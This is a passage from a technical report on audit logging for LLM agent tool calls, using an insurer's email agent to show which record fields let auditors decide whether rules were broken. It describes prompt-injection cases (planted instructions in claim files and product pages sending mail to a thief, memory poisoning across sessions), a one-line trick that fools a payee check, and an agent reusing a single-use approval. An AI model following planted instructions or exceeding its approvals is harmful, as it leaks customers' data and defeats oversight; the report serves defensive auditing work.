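N(issued) is the number of permissions the system has issued for this approval, N(admitted) is the number it has let through to execution, and N(effect) is the number of times the action happened. Before sending a request, the system marks one permission as in use and gives it a fixed key. If no answer arrives, it resends the request with the same key, and a service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

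The limit on effects depends on that service honoring the key. When Xu and colleagues tested a service that ignored the key, duplicates occurred, although the other two limits held. With a service that honored it, their system prevented all duplicates in the tests and took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per call. An ordinary ledger on a server, with the same counts and states, did equally well, so the benefit came from keeping the count in durable storage and not from the form of the token.

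Deciding when two calls are the same is also difficult. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for individual tools that convert equivalent calls to one standard form. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of different ones, the rules cut the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%, and they did not treat any of the different pairs as the same. Emails are a difficult case because Xu and colleagues include the complete arguments in their definition of an action. If the model had reworded c4 even slightly, the new email would normally have needed a new approval.

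An approval can also become outdated before anyone uses it. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state of the business data at the time of approval and allows it to be used only once. If someone approves payment of an invoice and the vendor is then blocked, the approval no longer authorises the payment. An insurer that adopted this rule would need to record the relevant state, or at least its version number, with the approval.

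### Outcome and time

The status of c3 is "unknown" because the call timed out, and checking for the mail afterwards may not show whether the call succeeded. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models recover from such failures, explains that a check may find nothing because the call failed, is still running, or finished without becoming visible. Finding nothing therefore justifies changing "unknown" to "failed" only if the check consults a source that can also rule out a late delivery.

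The distinction matters if the agent or harness acts on the status. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared an agent that simply retried with one that first checked whether the action had already happened. In a task called "activate_customer", the agent that simply retried duplicated the action in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs as faults became more severe, compared with 0%, 16% and 20% for the agent that checked. Recording an uncertain outcome as "unknown" rather than "failed" gives the software a reason to check before it retries. The check is another tool call, so it should have its own record.

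The list of statuses also needs a value for calls that the harness never sent. This value would cover c2 and approved actions that the software then loses, as happened in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

The size of a result is a crude but sometimes useful measure. A search for one claim that returns fifty times the usual number of bytes probably returned more than one claim. For an email, size adds almost nothing because the result is just a short confirmation.

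The "message_to_model" field identifies which of the harness's standard messages the model received after the timeout. Since these messages are fixed text, the insurer needs only a few bytes to look up the exact wording the model received before it retried.

The times show that the employee took about four minutes and 21 seconds to answer, long enough to have considered the request. If the answer had come after two seconds, an investigator would wonder whether anyone had read the request. The times also link the record to the mail service's log, which contains none of the harness's identifiers. If the service accepted a mail at 14:11:53, that mail belongs to c3, because the agent had not yet requested c4. This works only if the two clocks roughly agree. The harness sent the two requests about 33 seconds apart, so an error of one second wouldn't matter here, but an error of half a minute could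 lead an investigator to match the mail to the wrong call.

### What changes for c4

Only these fields differ in the record for c4:

```json
{
  "linkage": {
    "call": "c4",
    "lineage": { "basis": "in context", "calls": ["c1", "c2", "c3"] }
  },
  "decision": {
    "verdict": "allow",
    "reason_code": "APPROVAL_EXISTS"
  },
  "approval": { "use": 2 },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "succeeded",
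    "cause": null,
    "duration_ms": 840,
    "result_bytes": 64,
    "sanitisation": { "filter_version": "12", "removed": [] },
    "message_to_model": "result-1"
  },
  "time": {
    "requested": "2026-09-14T14:12:26.118Z",
    "decided": "2026-09-14T14:12:26.126Z",
    "sent": "2026-09-14T14:12:26.131Z",
    "ended": "2026-09-14T14:12:26.971Z"
  }
}
```

The approval still has the identifier a-55, and "given_for" is still c3. Nobody asked the employee about c4. The approval allowed one use, and the harness correctly counted this as the second but did not act on the count. The reason code suggests that the policy check tested whether an approval existed, but not whether the agent had already used it.

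Without the use number, an investigator could still find the repetition by searching for other records with the same approval identifier, as long as all the records survive and the search covers every agent that could have used the approval. The use number shows the repetition in a single entry.

The record does not label c4 a retry of c3, although people would ordinarily call it one. The model requested c4 as a new call, and the harness could detect the repeat only by comparing the two emails. Storing a fingerprint of the arguments is one way to allow that comparison later. If the harness itself had sent c3 again, the "attempts" field in c3's record would have been 2.

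### OpenTelemetry's conventions

An organisation that wants to follow a standard will probably look first at OpenTelemetry, which defines common names for the data in traces. The April 2026 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span called "execute_tool" for tool execution. These conventions still had "Development" status, so names and requirements could change.

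The only attribute this span always requires is the operation name, which should be "execute_tool". The error type is also required if the call ends in an error. The tool's name is recommended, as are the call's identifier and the tool's type and description when available. Arguments and results are opt-in, with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 has since made the tool's name a required part of the span's name.

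The overlap with the decision record is small:

| Group | On the execute_tool span |
|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing (attributes for agent and model exist, but not on this span's list) |
| Linkage | Call identifier, and the trace's own link to the step that started the call |
| Tool | Name, type and description, but no version or fingerprint |
| Decision | Nothing |
| Approval | Nothing |
| Outcome | Error type, with "timeout" as one of the examples |
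| Time | Start and end of the span |

The span for c3 would carry the error type "timeout". A careful reader would take this as an unknown outcome, but a dashboard that counts errors would count the call as a failure. The denied call c2 might have no span, because the convention describes tool execution and c2 never ran.

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository so that they could develop independently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes that moved. None of them records a verdict, a matched rule, a policy version, an approver, a use count or the user on whose authority the agent acts. The list does have separate attributes for the model that the harness requested and the model that generated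 the response. Both are worth recording, because a provider may serve a more specific version than the one requested.

For the content of model calls (instructions, inputs and outputs), the April text offers three options:

1. Record no content. This is the default.
2. Record the content on the spans, for example in testing, or where the trace storage meets the privacy rules that apply.
3. Store the content elsewhere and record a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the external store can have its own access controls.

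For the third option, the text has a to-do note where a common format for the references should be. It also recommends running the code that uploads content whether or not the tracing system keeps the span. A team that keeps one trace in twenty could therefore store payloads for calls whose spans it didn't keep.

Tool arguments and results can still end up in the trace when they are left off the tool span. The chat history that the harness sends to the model contains earlier tool calls and their results, and OpenTelemetry's example of recorded input messages includes both. If the insurer's developers turned on message recording for model calls, the text of claim 4471 would appear on the next model call's span, even if the tool span were set to omit it.

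Kube Agentic Networking, a project of the group behind the Kubernetes system for running software on clusters of machines, has proposed attributes that would fill part of the gap. One would record whether a policy check led to "allow" or "deny", and another whether the check itself ended in success, failure or "unknown". The project also proposes a separate span for each rule the check evaluates, which would show the rules that did not match as well as the one that did. The proposal would need another value for c3, since "hold" is neither "allow" nor "deny". Its "unknown" refers to the check, so it would not describe the timeout.

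The omissions fit the conventions' purpose. *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, by TinyFish, a vendor in this field, argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs, while an auditor also needs records of authorisation and approval. An insurer that already has OpenTelemetry traces could keep its decision records separately and join them to the traces through a shared call identifier.

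### What existing logs keep

Research logging systems have much the same gap. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs published between 2024 and August 2026. For the 16 studies mainly about producing logs, they compared which kinds of information each system records. The systems commonly record inputs and results, timings and costs, and the context of a run, but fewer record reasoning or permissions.

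Their fairly strict definition of permission information covers granted permissions, access scopes, constraints on authorisation, and execution privileges. A log that only identifies the agent does not qualify, because an identity does not show what the agent was allowed to do. One of the qualifying systems intercepts calls at a shared gateway and links each action to the authority delegated for it.

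Wang and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that logging code can read inputs, outputs and timings directly from a running program, but can record permissions only if someone has connected them to the action. Mellafe Zuvic's audit of frameworks suggests that many agents have no per-call permission to record, which may also contribute.

The usual log in this literature thus keeps the payload, with its exposure risk, and omits the rule and the permission, which makes it nearly the opposite of a metadata-only record. For the insurer, it would contain the text of both emails and the claim, but perhaps nothing about why the policy check stopped one call and held the next. The comparison covers 16 research systems and includes no survey of commercial products, so it shows what researchers have tended to build rather than what companies log. Still, a team that wants decision records should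 expect to write the code for them itself.

### The model's stated reason

The record for c3 has a reason code from the policy check but no reason from the model, which some developers want. Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, can add a field to a tool's arguments in which the model states why it is making the call. The harness includes this field in the schema like any other argument, the model fills it in, and the harness can remove it before running the tool. A few of the research systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues also record the agent's reasoning. One stores the agent's intentions and plan revisions at each step.

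Other designs leave reasoning out. OpenTelemetry's list has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens (pieces of text) a model used, but none specifically for a call's stated reason. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) excludes the agent's explanation from the description of the action that a person approves.

The reason is worth recording because it may be the only clue to how the model interpreted its situation. Suppose the model had given "first mail failed" as its reason for c4. The harness had recorded the outcome as unknown, so something went wrong between that record and the model's next call. If "timeout-1" reads "sending failed", the stated reason fits the message, and the insurer should rewrite the message. If it reads "the mail may already have gone out", the model's text contradicts the message it had just received. That contradiction would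 be harder to spot without the stated reason.

But a stated reason is text that the model generated, and it may not describe what led to the call. Suppose the reason for c3 were "the customer asked for a copy". The customer's message m-2 would show whether that was true. The model could have generated the same sentence if a planted instruction in the claim file had prompted the email, and an investigator who accepted the reason without checking could miss that instruction.

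The harness can observe only that the model requested this tool, after this user message, with these results in its context. An investigator who infers a motive from those facts may be wrong, but someone who disagrees can still use the facts. Reasoning that software reconstructs afterwards is even further from what was observed. Wang and colleagues describe a system that infers candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, and note that the agent itself never produced this reasoning. A record that mixed observed facts, the model's claims and later reconstructions in one "reason" field would be worse than a record without reasons.

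A free-text reason can also put sensitive content into a metadata-only log. To justify an email, the model might write "The customer needs the letter about her cancer treatment sent to her employer", which is a good reason but contains most of what the insurer wanted to keep out of the log. Asking for a reason can even change the call, because the model generates text in order. A reason placed before the recipient and body becomes part of the text from which the model generates them.

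For the insurer, a short list of codes seems the best compromise. The model would choose a value such as "user request", "retry after error" or "other", and the harness would store it in a field called "claimed_reason", away from the policy's reason code. A code loses the nuance of a full sentence, but it can't leak a diagnosis, and the field's name makes clear that the reason is the model's own claim. If the calls are risky enough to justify keeping the full sentence, it belongs with the payload and needs the same protection.

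## When a record is enough to tell whether a rule was broken

The complaint about the mail raises the question of whether the insurer's agent broke a rule. A record alone is enough to tell only if it includes the necessary fields, and developers choose the fields long before anyone complains.

### What a verdict needs

*Auditable Agents* starts from the finding that an auditor should be able to reach about an action and works back to what a system has to record. The finding has five parts:

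V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Part | Meaning | Condition it depends on | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The action under audit | Action recoverability | The mail in c4 |
| c | The context of the action | Lifecycle coverage | An earlier denial, an approval and a timeout |
| ν | "Comply" or "violate", under a stated policy | Policy checkability | Whether c4 needed a new approval |
| r | The responsible component, or a chain of components and people | Responsibility attribution | The customer, the agent, the harness and the employee |
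| σ | The record's protection against changes | Evidence integrity | Whether the developers could have edited the log |

Each condition is on this list because it can fail while the other four hold. For example, a log could contain every email that the insurer's agent sent but omit the denial of c2. An auditor could not then tell whether c3 was a routine email or a way around a refusal.

The argument is informal, and a different form of verdict would require a different list of conditions. The researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system using all five conditions. They treat privacy as a constraint on how a system meets the conditions, and they do not settle how much a record can omit and still support a verdict.

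### Covered and recoverable

An action is covered if it appears in the log at all. It is recoverable if enough of its fields survive for someone to reconstruct what happened. A log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the call without making it recoverable. *Auditable Agents* measures the two separately:

- **Action coverage rate** is the share of policy-relevant steps about which the log has at least one field.
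- **Record fidelity** looks only at the covered steps. For each one, it takes the fields needed to reconstruct the step's effect and works out what share of them the log has. It then averages these shares.

The insurer's afternoon has five policy-relevant steps, the four calls and the employee's approval. Suppose we need four fields to reconstruct an email (tool, recipient, text and status) and four to reconstruct a claim reading (tool, claim number, returned text and status). A bare log with the tool, time and status of each call covers four of the five steps, so its coverage rate is 0.8. It has two of the four fields needed for each call, the tool and status, so its fidelity is 0.5.

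Decision records cover all five steps, but their fidelity is only 0.6 because they include every field for the approval and, like the bare log, only half the fields for each call. A log of payloads without decisions has a fidelity of 1, although it contains no trace of the approval. A high fidelity score therefore does not mean that an auditor can answer their question from the log.

A third measure, the structural policy decidability rate, is the share of policies for which an auditor can tell from the log whether the policy was followed. A structural policy is one that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking it against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or ⊥ (undecidable).

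### One missing field

According to Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents*, a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains.

In symbols, let π be a structural policy and F(π) the set of fields it needs. Let S(π) be the steps whose entries could help to decide it, and assume that there is at least one. Let F̂(s) be the set of fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log L. Then:

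If some field f in F(π) is missing from F̂(s) for every s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Deciding π requires every field in F(π) to appear in the union of the sets F̂(s), taken over all steps s in S(π).
2. The field f is in none of those sets, so it is not in their union.
3. F(π) therefore has a member outside the union, and π is undecidable.

The researchers admit that this is not a deep result, and the proof does little more than apply the definition of "decidable". But it means that logging more events can't make up for leaving out a field that a rule depends on. If no entry has a field for approvals, the rule "outside mail needs prior approval" is undecidable whether the log has ten entries or a million.

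In the proposition, "needs" has to mean needed in the case at hand. A mail to a colleague complies with the rule on outside mail whether or not anyone approved it, so a log without approvals can still settle that case. The converse of the proposition does not hold. If the log has the recipient for c2 but not for c3, the field is not missing from every entry, yet nobody can tell whether c3 broke the rule.

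*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to the framework, gives a test that handles both cases. The test is whether two possible histories would leave exactly the same records, with the rule kept in one and broken in the other. If so, any method that reads only those records must give the same answer for both. Either "kept" or "broken" would be wrong for one of them, so a method that never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".

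Under the test, an auditor can also treat a missing approval as a violation only if the log of approvals is complete for the period in question. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent has sent an email, and no surviving record contains the approval it needed. However, the approval log for that hour was lost when someone moved it to new storage. The approval may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

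Confirming a general claim takes more evidence than refuting it. One mail that clearly went out without approval refutes "a person approves every outside mail". Confirming the claim requires an approval for each such mail in the log and evidence that none are missing from it.

### Four rules and four logs

Suppose the insurer has these rules:

1. Mail to an outside address needs prior approval.
2. One approval covers one execution.
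3. No mail goes to an outside address after the agent has read health data.
4. No mail contains data about any customer except the one the agent is serving.

Suppose also that it might have kept any of four logs. The bare log has the tool, time and status of each call. The second log consists of decision records. The third adds the raw arguments and results to the bare log, but has nothing about principals, rules or approvals. The fourth combines the second and third. This is what an auditor could conclude about the four calls:

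| Rule | Bare log | Decision records | Payload without decisions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prior approval | Undecidable | Kept | Undecidable | Kept |
| 2. One execution | Undecidable | Broken by c4 | Undecidable | Broken by c4 |
| 3. Health data | Undecidable | Undecidable | Broken | Broken |
| 4. Other customers | Undecidable | Undecidable | Depends on the text | Decidable by a reader |

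The decision records are enough to tell whether the agent broke either of the first two rules. They show that c3 had an outside recipient, that employee-17 approved it, and that the harness sent it 15 milliseconds later. The record for c4 lists the same approval, which came before that call too, so the agent kept rule 1. But the approval allowed only one use and c4 was the second, so c4 broke rule 2.

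This verdict counts each call the harness sends as an execution. If rule 2 counted delivered emails instead, someone would have to check the mail service's log to tell whether the rule was broken, because the status of c3 is "unknown".

The decision records also could not show whether a stricter version of rule 1 was broken. The example policy in Zhao's paper requires an approval that names the recipient and the exact attachment, but the insurer's records do not show whether c4 went to the same address as c3. A draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for agent identity has a similar gap. According to Zhao, its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

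The payload log is better for checking rule 3, because a reader can find the diagnosis in the claim and the outside address in the email. The decision records show only that the agent read a claim, and a claim for lost luggage, for example, might contain no health data. But the payload log is useless for rules 1 and 2 because it doesn't record approvals, so a reader can't tell whether any were given.

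Checking rule 4 can require both logs. Suppose the agent was serving the customer with claim 4417 and opened 4471 by mistake. The claim and the mail would then be about the same person, so the payload log would show no error. The principal in the decision record would show that it was the wrong person. If the mail contained data about two customers, however, the payload log would be enough, since at least one of them must be wrong.

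Someone also has to read the mail and judge whom it is about. *Auditable Agents* covers only structural policies and lists rules like this one as an open problem. Of the three structural rules, an auditor can decide none from the bare log, two from the log with decision records, one from the log with payloads, and all three from a log with both. The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on which rules the insurer happens to have. But decision records and payloads can't replace each other, because an auditor can use each to decide a rule that the other leaves open.

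### How much of a real rulebook a program can check

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, studied the same difficulty long before LLM agents. They represented a log as a table in which every statement is true, false or unknown. Their program checks as much of a policy as the log allows and outputs a "residual policy" containing only the conditions that cannot yet be checked from the log. When more information arrives, the program runs again on the residual policy.

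They applied this to the 84 clauses about sending information in HIPAA, the US rules on health privacy. They estimated that a program could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Many of the other conditions depend on human judgement. For example, one clause allows a hospital to send information to the police if it believes a death was suspicious. These estimates cover only one law, and an insurer's own rules may be simpler. Still, the estimates suggest that rules like rule 4 are common where privacy is concerned, and that better logging alone would not let a program check them.

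The residual policy is useful for metadata-only logging. When the insurer checks rule 3 against its decision records, the only open question is whether claim 4471 contained health data when the agent read it. An employee with access to the claims system could probably answer that without opening either email. The log would not need its own copy of the diagnosis, as long as the claims system keeps old versions of its files.

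### Attributes computed at the policy check

The insurer could have avoided even that question by recording the answer in advance. The policy check reads the recipient's address in order to apply the rules. It can compare the address with the company's list of domains, record that the recipient is outside, and leave the address out of the log. The decision record for c3 would then have a few more fields:

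```json
{
  "attributes": {
    "recipient_outside": true,
    "domain_list_version": "17",
    "health_data_in_context": true,
    "health_label_from": ["c1"]
  }
}
```

With these fields, the record shows that c3 broke rule 3, although it contains neither the address nor the diagnosis. The health attribute takes more work than the other because the policy check for c1 runs before the claim comes back. The harness or the claims system must label the result when it arrives, and the harness must then make the label available to every later check.

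The policy check should compute these attributes for every mail, including those it allows. The reason code in the original record can't reliably replace them. It was "OUTSIDE_RECIPIENT" for c3 but "APPROVAL_EXISTS" for c4, so it does not directly show where c4 was going. If the check wrongly allowed an outside mail without approval, the reason code might show nothing about the recipient either.

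A computed attribute can even be better evidence than the raw value. If the insurer buys another company in October, an address that was outside in September may now count as inside. An auditor with only the address would need the old list of domains to reach the right answer. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark with tasks such as opening an account, handles such changes by replaying each run in a fresh copy of its test environment, so the researchers can test their ten rules against the data as it was at each call. A company can rarely replay its own past so exactly, so it has more reason to record the computed attribute at the time of the call.

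Attributes can also describe more complicated properties. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model rates each call on five attributes, including whether the tool suits the user's request and whether the arguments do. In one test, the user's task requires a money transfer, but an attacker has planted an instruction to pay the attacker's account using the same tool. The tool suits the request but the arguments don't, so the system blocks the payment. A log of these attributes would let an auditor tell the two transfers apart without storing an account number, but the auditor would have to rely on the model's judgement of what suited the request.

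The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on an earlier judgement. Garg and colleagues distinguish a message that the sender has tagged as containing certain information from one that does contain it. A program can check the tag, but the tag may be wrong. If the insurer's labelling software overlooked the diagnosis, the attribute would be false, and the record would show that the agent had kept rule 3. Someone would need to see the claim itself, not just the record, to discover the mistake.

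Attributes also help only with rules that the record's designers foresaw. Suppose that, after the complaint, the insurer wants to know whether the agent has ever sent health data to free webmail accounts. The outside attribute doesn't help, because it is "true" for both a hospital's address and a webmail address. *Auditable Agents* points out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace. In this case, the insurer might still find the addresses in the mail service's log, if the service has kept them.

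*Brain API* (2026) illustrates how much an audit depends on deciding in advance what to record. The researchers posed six questions that an auditor might ask about a decision. They could answer all six using only the detailed record that their system produces for each decision, but an average of two using an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests. The comparison favors the detailed record, however, because the researchers designed both the record and the questions, and two of the questions concern alternatives that an ordinary checker never receives.

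Even with these limits, evidence is worth recording when the agent acts. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), which builds on *Auditable Agents*, argues that trust should rest on a certificate made at the moment of decision, as well as on what auditors assemble afterwards. Some facts, such as whether an address was external on a given day, may be convenient to record only at that moment.

### A test on recorded runs

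Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether existing records of agents are enough to check rules about approval and timing. They used only runs already recorded in public benchmarks. One benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in material such as emails can hijack an agent. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a series of calls that look harmless individually.

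The researchers sorted the calls into classes by looking for keywords in the tools' names. They then passed the STAC events to MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against logical rules, and used their own implementation of the same rules for AgentDojo. The five general rules covered deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices. The rule for deletion was:

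□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The square means "always", and the black diamond means "at some time in the past". The formula requires every destructive action to have an earlier matching approval, so it has the same form as the insurer's rule 1.

The records contained almost no approvals. There were none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs that used GPT-4o, and a search of tool names found them in only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks. Without approvals, the rules flag every action of a risky type. They flagged 36 of the 123 AgentDojo runs that contained no attack (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8%). Among the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of these attack-free runs, because ordinary customers ask for payments too. The rules also flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

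Adding an approval field to AgentDojo's logs would not have helped. In that benchmark, the user gives the task in a single message and cannot approve anything later, so the field would always have been empty. The flags correctly identified that the agent acted without a separate approval, but they did not show whether the user wanted the action.

In STAC, users do reply during the run. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages for clear permission, they found it in 39 attacks instead of 6. The permission came before the harmful step, and so could have counted as approval, in only three of the 39.

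For comparison, the researchers looked at τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before the change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools is for approvals, so the permission appears only in the conversation. A log of tool calls would not include it, even with every payload recorded, unless the harness turned the user's "yes" into an approval entry.

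AgentDojo and STAC also recorded the order of events but not the times, so their logs can't be used to tell whether a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" was broken. The researchers had to write their own logs to demonstrate such a rule. In these, the same data export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain. The insurer's decision record already has the timestamp, actor, tool, approval and session. Several of the others, such as the recipient and the two states, could expose personal data if the insurer stored them raw. The proposal offers little guidance on handling personal data because it is meant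 for benchmarks, where the data is usually invented.

The study also contains two warnings for anyone who wants to store computed attributes instead of raw values. One comes from a mistake the researchers found in their own keyword list. They had included "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but it also matched the end of "slack" in the names of tools that add and remove users of the messaging program Slack. As a result, 595 ordinary calls counted as approvals, and each one turned off every later rule in its run. The researchers could correct this because they still had the tools' names. They could not have recalculated the value from a log that contained only "approved: true".

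The other warning concerns a more precise payment rule, which flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. For GPT-4o, this reduced the number of harmless banking runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25 (44% to 24%). That sample is small, but the effect also held across other models. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the more precise rule removed 75 flags and added none. A harness could store the result of the payee check as "known payee" and omit the account number.

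An attacker can manipulate the comparison. The researchers took 403 successful attacks that the rule had flagged and added one line of text to each, written to look like an account entry for the attacker. The test then counted the payee as known in 94% of them. When they changed the test to accept a payee only if the account number came from the response to a lookup that the agent itself had made, the added line never worked. The two versions of the test had given identical results without the added lines. A log containing only "known payee: true" would not show which version produced the value, so the record should also include the version of the test and the identifier of the lookup.

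## What metadata can and cannot show without the arguments and results

Suppose the insurer's agent sends two emails in one day, each after reading the same claim. One goes to the customer, and the other goes to a thief because someone has hidden an instruction in a document attached to the claim. Both addresses are outside the company, so the policy check holds both calls under rule mail-07. Each time, employee-17 sees what looks like an ordinary private address and approves the call. Both emails go out at the first attempt, and the mail service confirms each with the same 64 bytes.

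The two decision records differ only in their identifiers and times. Even the computed attribute "recipient_outside" is true in both. A reader could only guess which record describes the theft.

A payload log would contain both addresses, and the insurer could compare them with the one in the customer's file. A computed attribute recording whether the address matched would also distinguish the two records, but only if someone had thought to add it in advance.

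### Two positions on what counts as evidence

In *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like*, a post for the software vendor Archestra, Chi writes that a log with only a tool name, a time and a user "is not evidence". Chi's example is an incident in which someone asks which tool call leaked a customer's record. They can't tell from those three fields, and they can't recover what the log left out because the client has usually discarded the inputs, outputs and conversation by then.

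Chi's minimum record includes the caller's identity, the tool's version, the full input and output, and the last few turns of the conversation. It also includes a "replay key", a hash that identifies the exact call so that an investigator can rerun it in a test environment. If a team can keep only the input or the output, Chi recommends the input, because it is almost impossible to reconstruct, whereas a rerun can sometimes reproduce the output.

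Chi wants the gateway to remove passwords and keys before storage and record their length. The post suggests a single pass of pattern matching for this, which would catch an access key but not a diagnosis in a paragraph of prose. Chi also wants the gateway to write the log, so the harness would have to send it the conversation, exposing that conversation to one more system. Rerunning c4 would show what the email tool does with that input, but not why the model generated it.

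Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agent security. They suggest storing hashes of the arguments and outputs, which in their view preserves auditability while keeping less data. Their sample log entry also includes the session, the plan step, the permission used, the policy version and decision, and labels for how far to trust the input and output data. With such entries, an investigator could find every call that used a certain permission after the agent changed its plan, without reading the arguments or outputs.

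There are good reasons to log less data. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found that 81 to 88% of calls by three models contained sensitive data the tool did not need. But the claim that hashes preserve auditability has little support. It appears in a single sentence about a sample entry in an appendix, and Chen and colleagues describe the samples as illustrative and not validated in production. The sample entry also contains the raw file path next to the hash of the arguments.

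That path would matter in the incident Chen and colleagues use as their main example. A coding agent follows an instruction hidden in a bug report, reads a file of cloud credentials, and sends the contents to an outside server. Nobody notices for days because the logs contain only normal-looking tool calls. Chen and colleagues blame the lack of a recorded link between the file read and the outgoing request. Recording it would help, but agents routinely read files and send requests, so a link between the two is suspicious only if the reader knows that the file held credentials. The reader has to learn that from the path or a label.

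Chi criticizes a log with three fields, while Chen and colleagues propose one with far more, so they disagree less than it seems. Neither tests the claim, but three recent experiments are relevant to it.

### A detector with and without the payload

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained software to tell attacked sessions from harmless ones after the sessions had ended. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks, such as managing files or a calendar. The attacks changed a tool's arguments, falsified its results or, in 81.9% of cases, did both.

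Zavrak compared two kinds of input:

- **Metadata:** the tool's name, a hash of the arguments converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the length of the response.
- **Content:** sentence embeddings of the arguments and the response, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

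| Input | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Neural network that treats the session as a graph of calls | 0.640 |
| Content | Three neural networks of that kind | 0.891 to 0.917 |
| Content | XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.975 |

These scores come from task-disjoint splits, in which no test task appears in the training data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random instead, the metadata score rose by 25.8 percentage points to 0.898, and the content score rose by 10.1 points to 0.992. These higher scores are inflated because a random split usually puts other runs of the same task in the training data. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector can learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. A score of 0.9 for a metadata detector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its developers split their data.

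The gap between 0.64 and 0.89 is less decisive than it looks because it concerns very sparse metadata. Zavrak's detector had no verdicts, approvals, rules or principals. At the insurer, it would have received the name of the email tool, a hash of the email converted to a number, and a response length. A hash can show whether two texts are identical, but it was close to useless as a number on a scale, because two nearly identical emails could land at opposite ends.

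As Zavrak acknowledges, the attacks mostly changed the contents of the arguments and results rather than the choice of tools, so most of the signal was missing from the metadata detector's input. An attack that made an agent call unfamiliar tools or repeat a payment would change the metadata more.

Eight models produced the harmless sessions, but only one, glm-4-flash, produced the attacked ones, so a detector could score well by recognising that model. Zavrak tested this for metadata by training a classifier to pick out glm-4-flash among harmless sessions. The classifier did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. Zavrak did not run this test on the embeddings, which might reflect the model's writing style. Some of content's advantage over metadata may come from this, but the dataset has too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to measure how much.

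The exact numbers also call for some caution. The metadata score is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Zavrak tested XGBoost only on content, so 0.975 and 0.640 come from different detectors as well as different inputs.

Even so, content probably helps a lot with attacks of this kind, though it is less clear that it would have exposed the insurer's thief. In one run, the best neural network caught just 36.8% of the 57 attacks that changed only the arguments, for example by substituting one file path for another. Different addresses have similar sentence embeddings. Simply comparing the address with the customer's file would work better than any of these detectors.

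Content was also weaker on a second dataset, ATBench, which has 999 shorter sessions and subtler attacks; the best AUROC was 0.784. Adding harmless sessions from a third source to the two datasets raised the AUROC to 0.986, but Zavrak warns that the detector may have partly learned to recognise where a session came from.

### What happens between tool calls

The harness can change the model's context and the agent's stored data between tool calls, and a tool-call log can miss these changes even if it includes every payload. Both sides of the dispute leave them out by assuming that the important events are tool calls. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia collect evidence from earlier experiments on how such changes go wrong.

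Many agents save notes to memory for later sessions. In one of these experiments, a web agent saved instructions planted in a product page to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. Suppose the insurer's agent saved a line from a claim file to memory as "send copies of this customer's letters to the following address". A week later, in another session, it would email that address without reading the claim again. The log of the second session would contain nothing suspicious before the email.

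Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. When software merges old notes to save space, it can keep a claim but drop the limits on how the agent may use it. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. The agent may then treat a remark from a document as an instruction.

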